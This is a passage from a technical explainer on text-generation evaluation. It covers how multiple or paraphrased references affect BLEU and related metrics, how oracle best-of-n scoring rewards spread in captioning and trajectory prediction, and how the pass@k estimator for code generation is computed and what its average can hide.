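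To test whether more references make the metrics more trustworthy, Gupta and colleagues had workers rate 500 replies, five for each of 100 conversations, and compared the ratings with the metrics' scores. With more references, the rank correlation between scores and ratings rose from 0.03 to 0.21 for BLEU-2, which counts matching words and word pairs. It rose from 0.11 to 0.22 for METEOR and from 0.19 to 0.28 for the best metric, which is based on embeddings. All eleven metrics improved, but their correlation with the ratings was still weak.

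The correlations rose steeply up to three to five references, then more slowly up to about seven, and levelled off at around eight. Gupta and colleagues take this to mean that four to eight references cover the space of replies well enough. But the correlations were still low at that point, so the metrics may instead have been unable to make use of further references. The right number probably also depends on the prompt. Gupta and colleagues point out that "Would you like to dance?" has fewer natural replies than "What did you do yesterday?", so a fixed number of references would do more good if more of them went to the second question.

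Several references can also be used to judge a whole set of outputs, with the recall score from the first section, which finds the closest output to each reference and averages the results. Unlike the count of references covered, recall measures how close the closest output is. In this experiment, workers marked which of a generator's five replies were appropriate and then rated how much the replies differed in meaning. Recall based on BLEU had a rank correlation of 0.21 with these ratings. Measures that ignore the references correlated negatively with the ratings. One of them, which scores each output against the generator's other outputs and counts low similarity as diversity, had a correlation of −0.15. Nonsense can score as diverse on that measure but adds little to recall.

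### Closest, pooled or averaged

Extra references can also raise the scores of wrong answers. *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (Bawden, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives "This did not bother anybody" and "Nobody was bothered by this" as paraphrases. If the first is the only reference and BLEU counts single words and word pairs, the second scores zero, although it is correct. "Nobody was bothered by anybody", an invented mistranslation, also scores zero. Adding the second sentence as a reference raises the correct output's score to 1. It also raises the mistranslation's score, to 0.77 if only the closest reference counts and to 0.87 if BLEU pools the two references, because "anybody" then matches the first reference while the other words match the second.

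Bawden and colleagues measured how often adding references changes whether sentence-level BLEU gives the better of two translations the higher score. Two English speakers wrote five paraphrases for each of 500 references, trying to make them as different as possible. Adding these paraphrases corrected 8.30% of the comparisons and introduced errors in 6.46%, a net gain of 1.84 percentage points.

In *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of combining references. They used OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 to rewrite each reference in ten ways, for instance with a different sentence structure, voice or level of formality. They checked how often BLEU ranked two translation systems in the same order as expert raters did. With the original reference alone, BLEU matched the raters on 71.5% of pairs. With all eleven references, this rose to 77.0% when the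 scores were averaged, 77.7% when only the closest reference counted, and 78.5% when the references were pooled using BLEU's own method.

The method of combining references mattered little for whole systems but a good deal for individual sentences. In English–German, the sentence-level correlation with the raters was 0.169 with one reference, 0.193 with the closest of eleven, 0.184 with pooling and 0.139 with averaging. Averaging was worse than using a single reference, probably because it lowers a translation's score for every reference the translation differs from. An evaluator who averages over more references still rewards a compromise between them.

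### One unusual reference

Ten references may also all favour the same kind of wording. Translators tend to follow the word order and sentence structure of the original, producing "translationese". Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, suspected that BLEU therefore favours systems that do the same. They had linguists reword German reference translations as much as possible while keeping the meaning, and used the result as the only reference.

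When a paraphrased reference replaced the standard one, BLEU fell from around 44 to around 15 for the best systems, but it ranked the systems better. Across 22 entries in a 2019 competition, the rank correlation between BLEU and human ratings rose from 0.72 to 0.79. Pooling references helped less. The correlation was 0.75 with two standard references and also with all four available references, two of which were paraphrases.

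Human raters ranked Facebook's entry first. Among the seven entries they liked best, BLEU ranked it sixth with the standard reference and first with the paraphrased one.

Freitag and colleagues also tested three systems they chose themselves. The first was trained only on existing translations. The second passed its output through another model that made the German more natural. The third was also trained on German text that a model had translated into English.

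| System | Human rating | BLEU, standard reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing translations only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With a model that makes the output more natural | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translated German text | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

With the standard reference, the system that people liked least gets the highest score. The paraphrased reference puts the systems in the right order, but by margins of 0.2 points, which noise could easily hide in a smaller test. Freitag and colleagues suggest that researchers may have discarded methods that improved translation because those methods lowered BLEU.

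The matching phrases help explain the result. For Facebook's entry, the four-token sequence that most often matched the standard reference was the German for ", he said.", with 28 matches. The top matches with the paraphrased reference were phrases such as "Wheeling, West Virginia", which carry information and are hard to reword. Stock wording gets credit against a standard reference but mostly not against an unusual one. Any particular alternative wording also gets little credit against the unusual reference, which is why all the scores against it are so low.

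This also explains why pooling didn't help. According to Freitag and colleagues, the standard reference already provides most of the matches that a paraphrase does. Pooling the two therefore leaves the scores, and their bias toward translationese, almost unchanged. To benefit from the paraphrase, evaluators have to use it in place of the standard reference.

Paraphrasing the references is somewhat expensive because a skilled person has to rewrite every sentence. Raters also judged the paraphrases slightly less accurate than the original references (81.8 against 85.3 out of 100), although Freitag and colleagues think this is partly because a translation that follows the source text's structure is easier to check.

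### References written by language models

Machines can write paraphrases much more cheaply than people, but these helped only a little in a 2020 study by Bawden and colleagues, who used paraphrasing models to add up to twenty references per sentence in translation into English. Adding five references raised the average correlation between BLEU and human ratings of whole systems by about 0.02, while the best metrics in the same competition beat ordinary BLEU by 0.08. Most of the gain came with the first paraphrase, and adding ten or twenty instead of five brought no further improvement.

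More diverse paraphrases generally helped more, even when they were less accurate. Random sampling worked best among the ordinary automatic methods, and its paraphrases were the most varied and the least faithful to the original meaning. Bawden and colleagues did slightly better on average for whole systems by generating paraphrases that contained phrases used in many of the translations being tested. This is useful for finding out what is possible, but it would be unsuitable for a competition because the entrants' wording would influence the references used to score them.

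Larger language models wrote more useful extra references. In the study by Tang and colleagues, adding ten GPT-3.5 rewrites raised BLEU's accuracy from 71.5% to 77.7% and BERTScore's from 77.4% to 82.1%. COMET gained only 1.1 points, but its accuracy with a single reference was already 82.8%, higher than BLEU's with eleven. At least in translation, then, switching from BLEU to COMET improved accuracy more than giving BLEU ten more references. Tang and colleagues found that the gains for neural metrics levelled off as the number of references grew, and suggest that generating more than twenty may not be worthwhile.

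Paraphrases, like better measures of similarity, deal only with the variety in how people word an answer. That is most of the variety in translation, but in conversation it is the smaller part of the problem, and only independently written answers help with the rest.

Language models can also write the references. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) took about 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and say which they prefer. They used other language models' answers to the same prompts as references, and checked whether users had preferred the answer with the higher BLEU. With five references, they had 74.2% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer would have been right 65.1% of the time. The larger of two reward models, which are neural networks trained on large numbers of human preferences, was right 75.6% or 77.6% of the time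 (the paper gives both figures).

That is a high result for a metric from 2002, and most of it came from having one good reference. A single reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave more than 72%. One from a very small model gave 60.9%, which is worse than going by length. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a strong model, gave only 69.5%, probably because they were on average 4.5 times as long as the answers they were used to score.

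This is compatible with the poor correlations in dialogue, because answers on Chatbot Arena are often long, which gives a good answer many chances to share facts, headings and phrases with the reference. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English, and the better answer gets a higher BLEU for having both languages and the right number. The two answers being compared also come from different models, which may differ a lot in quality, so BLEU can score the better one higher even if it also rewards typical wording. BLEU did badly in mathematics, where the same result can take many forms.

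The larger worry is that such references may favour models that write like the one that produced them. Freitag and colleagues showed that human references favour translations in the translators' own style, and there is little reason to think that a language model's references would be neutral. A test with references from one company's model could give an advantage to that company's other models, or to models trained on their outputs. The gains that Tang and colleagues report and the 74.2% agreement do not rule this out, since both are averages over many systems and could conceal a bias towards a few. Using references from several unrelated models should reduce the risk, unless the models have all come to write alike.

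Chang and colleagues also used BLEU as a training reward. A seven-billion-parameter model's average score on four instruction benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6, nearly as high as with a reward model (45.9), even though training on BLEU would seem to invite the problem described in the previous section. On creative tasks, where one would expect a single reference to do the most harm, the two methods scored about the same, at 66.7 and 67.2.

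However, these benchmarks score one greedily decoded answer per prompt, so a model that had learnt to give everyone the same good poem would do well on them. Chang and colleagues didn't measure how much a model's answers to one prompt differ, so their result is only weak evidence about diversity. One small sign of uniformity is that, after training with BLEU, a smaller model began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", a word found in fewer than 1% of the references. Similarly, after training with the reward model, 70.6% of answers began with "Sure!"

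## How the best of n outputs scores against a reference

Giving the same answer every time is an advantage only when each generator gets one attempt. Many tests instead draw *n* outputs for each prompt, compare each with the reference and keep the highest score. This is called oracle best-of-*n*, where the "oracle" is whoever picks the best output, because doing so requires seeing the reference.

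### Several tries at one reference

In the break-in call, the reference is reply *i* with probability $h_i$. One output misses it with probability $1-g_i$, and *n* independent outputs all miss it with probability $(1-g_i)^n$. The chance that at least one of them matches is therefore

$$E[\text{best score}] = \sum_i h_i\left(1-(1-g_i)^n\right)$$

This is the earlier formula for several references with *g* and *h* swapped. For Faithful, *g* and *h* are the same, so it scores 0.60 with either two outputs and one reference or one output and two references. Fixed scores higher with extra references but not with extra outputs.

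The table adds a fourth generator, Half-valid, which produces gibberish half the time and otherwise picks evenly among the three good replies. Each good reply has a probability of one in six.

| Outputs | Fixed | Faithful | Even | Half-valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
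| 10 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

Faithful scores higher than Fixed from two outputs on. Even scores almost as high as Faithful at five outputs and higher from six on, because the remaining misses are then mostly on the rarest reply, a promise to send someone. Faithful fails to produce that reply in six outputs 26% of the time, and Even 9%. Half-valid scores higher than Fixed from four outputs on, although half of its outputs are gibberish and all of Fixed's are valid.

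As *n* grows, the score approaches the combined probability of all the replies a generator can produce, however rarely. This limit is 0.5 for Fixed and 1 for the other three generators.

The best generator for this test also changes with *n*. At the optimum, a small increase in any reply's probability must raise the score by the same amount, so $h_i(1-g_i)^{n-1}$ is equal for all replies. With two outputs, the best probabilities are 61.3, 35.5 and 3.2 percent, which are more concentrated than people's answers. With three they are 48.3, 33.3 and 18.3 percent, almost the same as Faithful's. With ten they are 36.8, 33.1 and 30.0 percent, which is close to Even. Tuning the temperature on best-of-ten will therefore tend to produce a higher setting than tuning it on single outputs, and neither setting necessarily matches people best.

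### Independent draws and planned lists

With independent draws, some attempts are wasted on repeats. Two draws from Faithful are the same reply 38% of the time. A generator that lists different replies avoids this. If it lists the question about the time and the question about injuries, it scores 0.80 with two outputs, while no independent sampler can score above 0.61 with two draws. Faithful needs four draws to pass 0.80.

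Best-of-*n* requires the outputs for one prompt to differ, but they don't have to be random. Beam search, for example, can return the same list of distinct texts on every call. If one model's top ten beam search outputs are compared with ten independent random samples from another model, the difference in scores reflects both how the outputs were chosen and the models' different probabilities.

A model can also learn to produce a good list through winner-takes-all training. It makes a fixed number of predictions for each input, and the training step adjusts only the one closest to the correct answer. According to Letzelter, Perera and colleagues (2024) in *Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators*, if the error is squared distance, each prediction settles at the average of the answers that are closer to it than to any other prediction. If the answers form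 two separate clusters, two predictions can therefore settle in one each, while a single prediction would land between them.

A list of this kind doesn't show how common each answer is, so Letzelter and colleagues use models that also estimate what share of answers fall nearest to each prediction.

Best-of-*n* is most developed in research on predicting movement, because a recording shows only one of the paths a driver or pedestrian might have taken. In *Likelihood-Based Diverse Sampling for Trajectory Forecasting*, Ma, Inala and colleagues (2020) give the example of an intersection where 90% of cars turn right and 10% go straight. They drew 100 independent samples from a model trained on this data, and none went straight. Their method, which chooses a set of paths together, included both directions with only two outputs.

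Independent sampling can't be the main reason for the failure, contrary to the paper's explanation. A generator that gave the straight path its true 10% probability would miss it in all 100 draws only about once in 38,000 sets of draws ($0.9^{100}$). The model must have given that path a much lower probability.

Their results on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives, are more informative. The table gives the average distance between the recorded path and the closest prediction, so lower is better. CoverNet is an earlier system that chooses from a prepared set of paths.

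| Method | 1 prediction | 5 predictions | 10 predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 4.01 | 2.86 | 2.19 |
| CoverNet | 4.73 | 2.14 | 1.72 |
| Set chosen together | – | 2.06 | 1.66 |

The independent sampler is ahead of CoverNet with one prediction but well behind with five, the same reversal as in the break-in call. The last row uses the same underlying model as the first, so its improvement comes entirely from how Ma and colleagues choose the set of predictions.

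They choose the paths so that each is likely according to the model and no two end close together. In one version of the method, dropping the likelihood requirement raised the best-of-five error from 2.06 to 8.06, and dropping the spacing requirement raised it to 5.95. With only five paths, spreading them out without regard to likelihood is worse than drawing them independently.

### When the score gives partial credit

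With partial credit, the best of several scores depends on both their average and their spread. Suppose that a generator's scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected best of *n* independent scores is

$$E[\text{best of } n] = \mu + \sigma e_n$$

where $e_n$ is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one draw, 0.56 for two, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. The next table compares two invented generators, one with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 5, the other with a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 12.

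| Outputs | Mean 60, spread 5 | Mean 55, spread 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 55.0 |
| 2 | 62.8 | 61.8 |
| 3 | 64.2 | 65.2 |
| 10 | 67.7 | 73.5 |

The more variable generator scores higher once $e_n$ exceeds the difference in means divided by the difference in spreads, which is 5/7, or about 0.71. This first happens with three outputs. Because $e_n$ grows ever more slowly, a larger difference in means takes many more outputs to overcome. If the variable generator's mean were 50, it would need nine outputs, and if it were 45, about forty.

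Only the spread in scores among outputs for the same prompt raises best-of-*n* above the average score. A greedy generator gives the same output each time it sees a prompt, so its best-of-ten is no higher than its score on one output, even if its scores vary widely across a test set because some prompts are harder than others. A published average with a standard deviation across prompts is therefore not enough to work out best-of-*n*.

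Some of the spread in scores comes from luck in matching the reference's wording, not from differences in quality. Taking the best score favors lucky matches, so the result can rise with *n* even if the outputs are all equally good. The normal distribution is also just a convenient approximation, since real metrics usually have a maximum that the best score can't exceed.

### Captions: the average, the best and the whole set

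*Analysis of diversity-accuracy tradeoff in image captioning* (Luo and Shakhnarovich, 2020) measures how several scores change as the number of captions per image increases. The best CIDEr score tends to rise, since each new caption is another chance to match the references. The average score hardly changes under random sampling, as expected for independent draws. It falls under beam search, because the extra captions come from further down the beam's ranked list and are worse.

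They also proposed AllSPICE, which extends SPICE to score the whole set by combining the details from all the generated captions before comparing them with the references. Repeating a correct detail doesn't change the score, a new correct detail raises it, and a wrong detail in any caption lowers it. In their experiment, AllSPICE fell as the sets grew, because another caption was more likely to add a mistake than a new correct detail.

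In *Text-Free Image-to-Speech Synthesis Using Learned Segmental Units*, Hsu, Harwath and colleagues (2020) proposed nearly the same measure, called M-SPICE, and gave a small example. The references contain four facts: there is a girl, there is a table, the girl is young, and she is sitting at the table. One generator produces two captions that both mention a girl sitting at a table. The other produces one such caption and another that mentions only a young girl.

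The first caption is entirely correct and covers three of the four facts, so its score is 0.86 (the harmonic mean of 1 and 0.75). That is the best score in both sets, so oracle SPICE is the same for both. The average score is higher for the repetitive set, at 0.86 compared with 0.76 for the varied set. Combining the captions in each set gives the varied set a score of 1 and the repetitive set 0.86. If the varied set had a third caption with two wrong facts, such as a dog and its position under the table, its combined score would drop to 0.80, but its oracle score would still be 0.86.

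Hsu and colleagues tested a system that describes images aloud, and they used speech recognition to turn its captions into text for scoring. These are its M-SPICE scores at four temperatures:

| Temperature | 1 caption | 2 captions | 5 captions | 10 captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.140 | 0.168 | 0.190 | 0.193 |
| 0.4 | 0.136 | 0.177 | 0.208 | 0.207 |
| 0.7 | 0.113 | 0.153 | 0.184 | 0.180 |
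| 1.0 | 0.076 | 0.108 | 0.134 | 0.130 |

The lowest temperature is best for one caption, and 0.4 is best for two or more. Higher temperatures do worse with any number of captions, because this score counts the mistakes in them. The scores rise as the number of captions increases to five, while Luo and Shakhnarovich describe a fall. This may be because the systems differ. A single caption from the speaking system covers little of what the references mention, so a second and third have more to add.

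Oracle scores don't always reverse the order either. Luo and Shakhnarovich compared decoding methods on sets of five captions, using the settings that gave each method its best AllSPICE. Three of them scored as follows, with higher numbers better throughout (CIDEr can exceed 1 here):

| Method | Average CIDEr | Oracle CIDEr | AllSPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1.073 | 1.444 | 0.261 |
| Diverse beam search | 0.919 | 1.413 | 0.271 |
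| Sampling at *T* = 0.5 | 0.941 | 1.364 | 0.255 |

Diverse beam search has a lower average score than sampling but a higher best score, which nearly matches that of ordinary beam search. Five captions may be too few for it to overtake beam search, or beam search's captions may be better.

Comparing training methods shows a clearer reversal. A model that Luo and Shakhnarovich trained to maximise CIDEr scored 1.211 on single captions, compared with 1.109 for the same model trained only to imitate human captions. With five captions per image, the CIDEr-trained model had the worse combination of accuracy and diversity in every setting they tried, and raising its temperature didn't fix this.

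Ippolito, Kriz and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Diverse Decoding Methods from Conditional Language Models*, found a similar narrowing with ten captions for each of 5,000 images. Captions sampled at a temperature of 0.7 had an average SPICE score of 0.170, about 12% below beam search's 0.194. Counting only the best of the ten captions for each image, sampling averaged 0.278, 2% below beam search's 0.283. At a temperature of 1, sampling was 31% below beam search across all captions and 13% below on the best of ten.

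The highest best-of-ten score in the comparison, 0.288, came from running a much larger beam search to get 100 captions, grouping similar ones together and keeping ten from different groups. Compared with ordinary beam search, choosing different captions in this way slightly raised the best score and slightly lowered the average, to 0.186.

### The best sampler is flatter than the truth

Some researchers use the best-of-*n* error to train models as well as to test them. Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, conclude that a model trained this way with many samples should end up learning roughly the square root of the true distribution, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

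Suppose we divide the range of possible outcomes into narrow bins of equal width. Let *f* be the probability that the true outcome falls in a given bin and *p* the probability that a sample does. About *np* of the *n* samples fall in that bin, and the distance from the true outcome to the nearest one is proportional to 1/(*np*). The expected error is therefore proportional to the sum of *f*/*p* over all the bins, which is smallest when *p* is proportional to $\sqrt{f}$.

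For example, suppose the reference falls in one region 90% of the time and in another, equally wide region 10% of the time. The best sampler puts 75% of its samples in the first region and 25% in the second, because adding samples to a sparse region shortens the distance from the reference to the nearest sample much more than adding them to a crowded one.

Thiede and Brahma's proof covers only outcomes that vary along a single line. They note that it extends to more dimensions if the distance to the nearest sample still shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, but normally it doesn't. In *d* dimensions, the number of samples within a small distance *r* of the truth is proportional to $np\,r^d$. The nearest sample is therefore at a distance proportional to $(np)^{-1/d}$, and minimising the expected distance gives

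$$p \propto f^{\,d/(d+1)}$$

The exponent is one half only when *d* = 1. In two dimensions it is two thirds, and the 90% and 10% become about 81% and 19%. In ten dimensions it is 0.91, and they become 88% and 12%. So under this approximation the best sampler's distribution is always flatter than the true one, but only slightly when *d* is large.

If the error is squared distance, the same steps give an exponent of *d*/(*d* + 2). *Theoretical Aspects of the SOM Algorithm* (Cottrell, Fort and Pagès, 2007) describes an older result by Zador with the same exponent, for fixed points placed as well as possible. In that result, the smallest possible average squared distance to the nearest of *n* points shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/d}$, and its size also depends on the integral of $f^{\,d/(d+2)}$.

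Thiede and Brahma's experiments agree with the square root more often than this approximation suggests. For a one-dimensional normal distribution and 256 samples, they tried a range of exponents and found the lowest error at 0.5, as both formulas predict. But the best exponent was also close to 0.5 in ten dimensions, even with few samples, which they called surprising. This is hard to explain, because with 100 samples in ten dimensions, the nearest sample should typically be closer if the samples come from the true normal distribution than if they come from its square root.

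They also trained a model on recordings of highway traffic and looked for the power that would best correct its predictions. It was 2.00, which undoes a square root, whereas the approximation gives 1.17 for the predicted paths, which had six coordinates. A possible reason is that vehicles on a highway differ mainly in how far they travel along the lane, so the paths may behave almost as if they had one dimension. For a pedestrian model whose training only partly used the best-of-*n* error, the best power was 2.50 at the first time step, 1.63 at the second, and below 1 by the third, where sharpening no longer helped.

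The flattening is well supported, but the exact square root holds only in a special case. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2023) repeat the square-root result without this restriction in their survey, *Multimodal Trajectory Prediction*.

Thiede and Brahma warn against comparing models by best-of-*n* alone, especially when only some of the models were trained on it, because it favours predictions that are too spread out. They recommend also reporting the probability each model gives to the position actually reached at each time step. This measure favours sharper predictions but doesn't check whether the positions form a sensible path.

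### Walking straight ahead, with random angles

A very simple predictor shows how much best-of-*n* scoring can reward spread. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) assumed that pedestrians keep walking at their latest speed and direction. Their predictor needs no training and uses only the last two recorded positions. They tested it on 1,950 pedestrians in five scenes, predicting their paths over the next 4.8 seconds.

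Two of the neural models in the comparison, Social GAN and SoPhie, produce varied paths, and the usual test keeps the best of 20. To compete on those terms, Schöller and colleagues made 20 predictions as well, turning each by a random angle with a standard deviation of 25 degrees. These are the average errors in metres:

| Predictor | Predictions | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 | 0.39 |
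| Constant velocity with random angles | 20 | 0.28 |
| Social GAN | 20 | 0.32 |
| SoPhie | 20 | 0.54 |

The random angles cut the error by more than a quarter, although they contain no information about the pedestrian. A typical angle gives a poor prediction, because someone walking at 1.3 metres per second covers about 6.2 metres over the prediction period, and a 25-degree turn moves the end of that path by 2.7 metres. But with 20 attempts spread to both sides, one is usually close to the path the person took.

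Social GAN beat the random angles in three of the five scenes (in one of them, its error was 0.18 metres against 0.24) and lost the overall average because of large errors in the other two, so this result doesn't show that the neural models learnt nothing. The simple predictor was also strong without the advantage of best-of-n scoring, since its single prediction had a lower average error than every other single-prediction method in the comparison, the best of which scored 0.44.

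Huang and colleagues call the underlying problem an "information leak", since the test uses the true path to choose the prediction it scores. They report that best-of-*n* had still become the default in this field. Best-of-*n* favours widely spread predictions and can also hide bad ones. A model that doesn't account for other people may predict a path straight through someone, and the score won't change if one of its other paths is close to the true path.

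### What a perfect selector would have to work with

Oracle best-of-*n* measures how well a system could do by generating *n* outputs and always picking the best, so Ippolito and colleagues report it as an upper bound on what diversity can contribute. The score doesn't measure how good an output is likely to be when there is no way to tell which is best.

Some tasks have a perfect selector. If a checker can reliably recognise a correct program, nine wrong attempts waste only computing time, and Half-valid's gibberish would do no harm. But an emergency operator has no reference to consult. At ten outputs Half-valid scores 0.84 and Fixed 0.50, yet if the operator read out one of the ten at random, half the callers would hear gibberish with Half-valid and none would with Fixed. The best-of-n score doesn't measure how close a real selection method comes to the oracle.

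With a single reference, a valid reply counts as "available" only if it is the one that a particular person gave. Four outputs from Half-valid include at least one valid reply 94% of the time, yet the oracle score is 0.52. The score for Even rises from 0.33 with one output to 0.98 with ten, but the caller is no better off, since the first reply was already valid. The score measures how well the outputs cover what people might say, which matters for a list of suggested replies but not for a system that sends only one.

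Coverage matters more when predicting movement. Huang and colleagues defend best-of-*n* for cases where the recorded behaviour was itself unlikely, such as a pedestrian zigzagging or a car suddenly cutting in. A model can reasonably rank such a path low, and a test of its top prediction would penalise it for doing so. Best-of-*n* gives it credit for including the path at all. But a self-driving car that receives 20 predictions also has to allow for the other 19, and if most of them are paths at random angles, it will slow down for movements nobody was going to make.

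## How pass@k is computed and what its average hides

Pass@k is used for tasks where a checker passes or fails each output. It is the probability that at least one of *k* sampled outputs passes, averaged over the tasks in a test. It comes from research on code generation.

### From matching programs to running them

At first, researchers scored generated programs much as they scored translations, by BLEU or by exact match with a program someone had written. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) points out that "if (b)" and "if (b == true)" do the same thing when *b* is either true or false, but their text doesn't match. The *SPoC* dataset therefore includes test cases for its 18,356 C++ programs, along with a plain-language description of each line.

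Kulal and colleagues reported the "success rate at *B*", the share of programs their system got right within *B* trials. Allowing 100 trials instead of one raised it from about 25% to 44.7%. The system produced up to 100 candidates for each line and tried combinations of them in order of probability, so its trials weren't random draws and never repeated a combination. It had access to only some of the tests while searching, and the one program it submitted had to pass hidden tests as well.

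The metric got its present form in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex. The paper also introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Chen and colleagues credit the metric to the *SPoC* paper, but they use independent random samples as the attempts. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

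*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* also compares the BLEU scores of Codex's working and broken programs, measured against the reference solution, on four randomly chosen problems. The two distributions overlapped heavily, and broken programs often scored higher than working ones, so BLEU could not reliably identify which programs worked. Four problems are a small sample, and BLEU might still rank a very good model above a very bad one.

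One of Codex's attempts at a function that checks for prime numbers tries every smaller number from 2 upwards as a divisor. It works for every number above 1 but wrongly classifies 1 as prime, so it fails the tests. A correct attempt has nearly the same loop plus a line that handles 1. Another correct attempt tries only odd divisors up to the square root and shares little text with the other two. If the first correct attempt were the reference, BLEU would probably score the broken program higher than the second correct one.

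### Counting sets of attempts

If a generator passes a task with probability *p*, then *k* independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. Pass@k for that task is therefore $1-(1-p)^k$, which can't be computed directly because *p* is unknown.

One could draw *k* samples and record whether any of them passes, but for a single task this gives only 0 or 1, which is a very noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw *n* samples, where *n* is at least *k*, and count the number *c* that pass. (They used 200 samples for values of *k* up to 100.) Any *k* of the *n* samples could have been the *k* attempts. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose them, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of these contain only failures. The share of choices with at least one success is therefore

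$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Each set of *k* samples contains only failures with probability $(1-p)^k$. The expected share of sets with only failures is therefore also $(1-p)^k$, even though the sets overlap. This makes the estimator unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment is the true pass@k.

Suppose 2 of 10 samples pass and *k* is 5. Of the 252 ways to choose five samples, 56 include neither passing sample, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 0.778.

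Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives 0.672, which is too low because the formula amounts to drawing five samples from the ten with replacement. The same failure can then be drawn more than once, which makes missing both successes more likely.

If the true success rate is 0.2, though, then 0.672 is exactly right and the unbiased estimator gives too high a value. The shortcut is still biased, and we can see why by considering the other results that ten samples could have given.

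| Successes in 10 | Probability if *p* = 0.2 | Shortcut | Unbiased estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.410 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.672 | 0.778 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.832 | 0.917 |
| 4 or more | 12% | 0.922 or more | 0.976 or more |
| Average | | 0.594 | 0.672 |

The shortcut's average is too low because the curve $1-(1-p)^k$ flattens as *p* rises, so unlucky samples lower the estimate more than lucky ones raise it. With 100 samples instead of ten, the average would be 0.664, so a model can seem to improve just because it was sampled more. Chen and colleagues found that some of this bias remains even when *n* is more than five times *k*.

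The binomial coefficients can be very large (there are 59 digits in $\binom{200}{100}$), so their code multiplies a series of fractions instead:

$$\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} = \prod_{i=n-c+1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{i}\right)$$

In the example, this is (1 − 5/9)(1 − 5/10) = 0.222, as before.

The formula holds only if the samples are independent attempts at the same task. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises the misuse of setting *n* to the number of test cases for a single program. If a program passed 8 of its 10 tests, the formula would then give a pass@5 of 1, even though the program is broken and was the only attempt. The formula also doesn't cover the way programmers usually work, which is to read the error message and fix the code, because each attempt then depends on the one before.

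### When no sample passes

If all *n* samples fail, the estimate is 0 for every *k* up to *n*, even though the model may still be able to solve the task. One HumanEval problem asks for a function that unscrambles a string, and a single Codex sample solves it with probability 0.005. At that rate, 200 samples would contain no success 37% of the time, and the estimated pass@100 would then be 0 when the true value is 0.39.

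If all $n$ samples fail, the upper limit on the success rate at 95% confidence is the *p* at which $(1-p)^n$ equals 0.05. This limit is 26% for ten failures, 1.5% for 200 and 0.03% for 10,000. Even a success rate of 0.03% would give a pass@10,000 of 95%.

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) analysed published results with 10,000 samples per task. Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed every attempt at 87 of 140 programming contest problems. If these problems are impossible for the model, 71.3% of all the problems should remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. A common correction, which adds half a success and half a failure to each count, lowers this to 67.8%. The data aren't enough to tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

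### Two models whose curves cross

Averaging the estimates across tasks can mislead even when each one is perfect. Suppose model A succeeds 30% of the time on every task, while model B always succeeds on 40% of tasks and never on the rest.

| Attempts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.40 |

B scores higher with one attempt, but A scores higher with two or more. The same reversal occurs with Fixed and Faithful in the break-in call. Any generator that uses greedy decoding behaves like B.

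A is more useful when many attempts are practical and a reliable checker is available, and B is more useful otherwise. B is also consistent. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) discusses a companion measure, pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts succeed. For two attempts, it is 0.09 for A and 0.40 for B.

B's successes all fall on the same tasks, but its pass@1 of 0.40 doesn't show this. A model that succeeded 40% of the time on every task would have the same pass@1, but its pass@10 would be 0.994. Putting a benchmark's average success rate into $1-(1-p)^k$ therefore overestimates pass@k whenever tasks differ in difficulty. On a single task, the shortcut is instead biased low.

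Reporting pass@k at several values of *k* would show the difference between A and B, but not which tasks each model can do, or why. A model that guessed among three possible answers, for example, would produce almost the same curve as A. The success rate on each task is more informative, and anyone who has computed pass@k already has it.

### Why the average improves so slowly

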